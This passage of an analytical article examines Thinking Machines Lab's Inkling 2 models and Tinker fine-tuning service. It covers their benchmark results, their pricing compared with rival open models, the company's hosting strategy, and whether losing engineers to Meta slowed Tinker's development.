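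The second generation was a bigger step. Inkling 2 Small came out on 5 November with 594 billion weights, 17 billion of them active. It scored 31 on the index and its predecessor 13, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). (Inkling-Small's score almost certainly fell from 40 to 13 because the index was made harder.) In a test of investment analysis, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 steps of reinforcement learning to match Inkling-Small after 200. In another test, it prepared the data, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model and fixed its mistakes on its own. This took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and reduced the smaller model's prediction error by about 15 percent. Almost any sensible fine-tuning reduces that error, so a comparison with a human engineer on the same budget would have been more useful.

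Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) also compares Inkling 2 Small with Muse Spark Open on coding. Inkling 2 Small is ahead on all five tests for which both have scores, including DeepSWE (72.1 percent to 60.0). So Thinking Machines could still compete with Meta's open models after losing seven founding members to Meta. These results are better evidence about the people who train its models than about Tinker.

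Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November, is small enough to run on a laptop. It has 26.4 billion weights and runs half of its 24 layers three times for every token, which adds computation without adding weights. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives it a score of 20, the same as Qwen3.8-27B, and puts its cost per task at about a sixth of Qwen's. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scored 28 and cost about a quarter as much as Inkling 2 Mini. Thinking Machines Lab offered Inkling 2 Mini on Tinker the day it was released, according to the lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026).

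### A shop for its own models

Before July, Tinker was a service for customizing other companies' models. Thinking Machines depended on those companies to keep publishing good weights, and any competitor with enough GPUs could offer the same models. Tinker still hosts far more models from other companies than from Thinking Machines, but the company now has several ways to favor its own.

For about a week, Inkling 2 Small was available only through Tinker, and customers who fine-tuned it couldn't download the result. Thinking Machines was waiting for outside testers to finish checking the model's safety, and then it published the weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) had pointed out in July that an open Inkling didn't commit the company to opening its later models. If the company ever keeps a model closed, customers will have to stay on Tinker to use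 it.

Another is price. The table gives the cost of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the November price list, with 200-token prompts and 128 answers of 256 tokens per step. Each pair has the same context length, the longest text a model can handle, and nearly the same number of active weights:

| Model | Developer | Context | Active weights | Training price per million tokens | 1,000 steps |
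|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 64K | 17 billion | $1.50 | $128 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 64K | 17 billion | $6.60 | $673 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 256K | 17 billion | $3.00 | $216 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 256K | 16 billion | $4.98 | $424 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 256K | 41 billion | $11.23 | $857 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 256K | 40 billion | $14.58 | $1,346 |

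The company's own model is cheaper in every pair, by more than 80 percent in the first. Size can't explain that gap, since Inkling 2 Small has more total weights than the Qwen model. Thinking Machines may have designed it to run cheaply on its own machines, or may be accepting a low margin to attract customers. Its costs aren't public.

However, the low price per token can be misleading. Sacra, which researches private companies, cites measurements in which Inkling 2 Small used about 150,000 tokens per benchmark task, at a cost of $1.18, while the older Inkling-Small used 37,000, at a cost of $0.20.

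Open weights also limit what the company can earn, because anyone who runs Inkling elsewhere pays Thinking Machines nothing for hosting. Several other companies offered Inkling from the start. Doubleword, which added it later, shut its version down on 30 October and recommended an Nvidia model instead, according to Doubleword's *Inkling*. Doubleword is only one small host, so this is weak evidence about demand, but its choice of replacement suggests that its customers weren't especially attached to the Inkling family.

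Thinking Machines is now trying to sell the hosting itself. Its "serverless inference", which lets customers use a model without managing machines, covers only Inkling models. In November it was still a test version, and anyone who wanted it for a real product had to ask to join a waiting list. Cloudflare's *Inkling* similarly describes one of Tinker's newer interfaces as suitable for light testing but not for products with heavy traffic.

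### How much the loss mattered

Thinking Machines arguably lost little. Gross and the others left behind a working design, its code and its manual, and their colleagues kept using all three. In November, the manual still described worker pools and clock cycles, and scripts still trained models with the same main functions. The company also added a model nearly three times as large as any before it, which it would have struggled to do if only one or two people had understood the scheduler. Investors don't seem to have been deterred either. 智东西 reports that the company was aiming for a valuation of 260 billion yuan, or about $39 billion, more than three times its value in July 2025. That figure is for the whole company, though, and probably owed more to Inkling than to Tinker's staffing.

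But the loss could also have been real and hard to see. Large projects take months, so some of the summer's releases must have been under way before April. The company also had several times as many staff as at its launch, and far more computing power. Tinker should have improved quickly with those resources, but it may have improved less than it would have if its original engineers had stayed. The Next Web called Meta's hiring a "systematic talent raid". If Meta chose the people it thought most valuable, the four probably mattered more than their 3 percent share of the staff suggests.

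Two gaps in the service fit this view. Tinker still lacks the full fine-tuning that the company expected to add in 2025. Hosted inference, which would have suited Lu well, was still unfinished more than six months after he left. But both gaps have other explanations. The company may have decided that full fine-tuning wasn't worth giving up shared base models. Hosted inference was a new product that had to wait for the Inkling models, and nothing links Lu to it.

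Tinker therefore very likely didn't need any of the four to keep running. We can't tell whether it would have developed faster with them, because we can't compare Thinking Machines with the same company had they stayed.

### What outsiders could measure

Some of the missing evidence may already be on users' computers. The Cookbook's training scripts save a log of each run, so someone who has run the same small job since before March 2026 could check whether training steps became slower or failures more common. Failures would be the better measure, because two moves to newer GPUs should have made each step faster even if the engineering got worse.

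The delay between the release of an open-weight model and its arrival on Tinker would show how fast the team works. It would need to be compared with the delay at other fine-tuning services, since some models are harder to support and the whole industry is speeding up. Suppose that just after the engineers left, Tinker's typical delay fell from ten days to five, while its competitors' fell from ten to two. Tinker would have fallen behind its competitors even though it had halved its own delay.

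The public history of the Cookbook and of Tinker's client software could show whether work slowed in the spring and whether anyone took over the parts that a departing engineer had maintained. But the server's code, where Gross's and Lu's experience would have mattered most, is private. The best evidence about work on the server would come from people who were there. They could say which projects the team dropped or postponed after March, and who was called when a worker pool failed at night.
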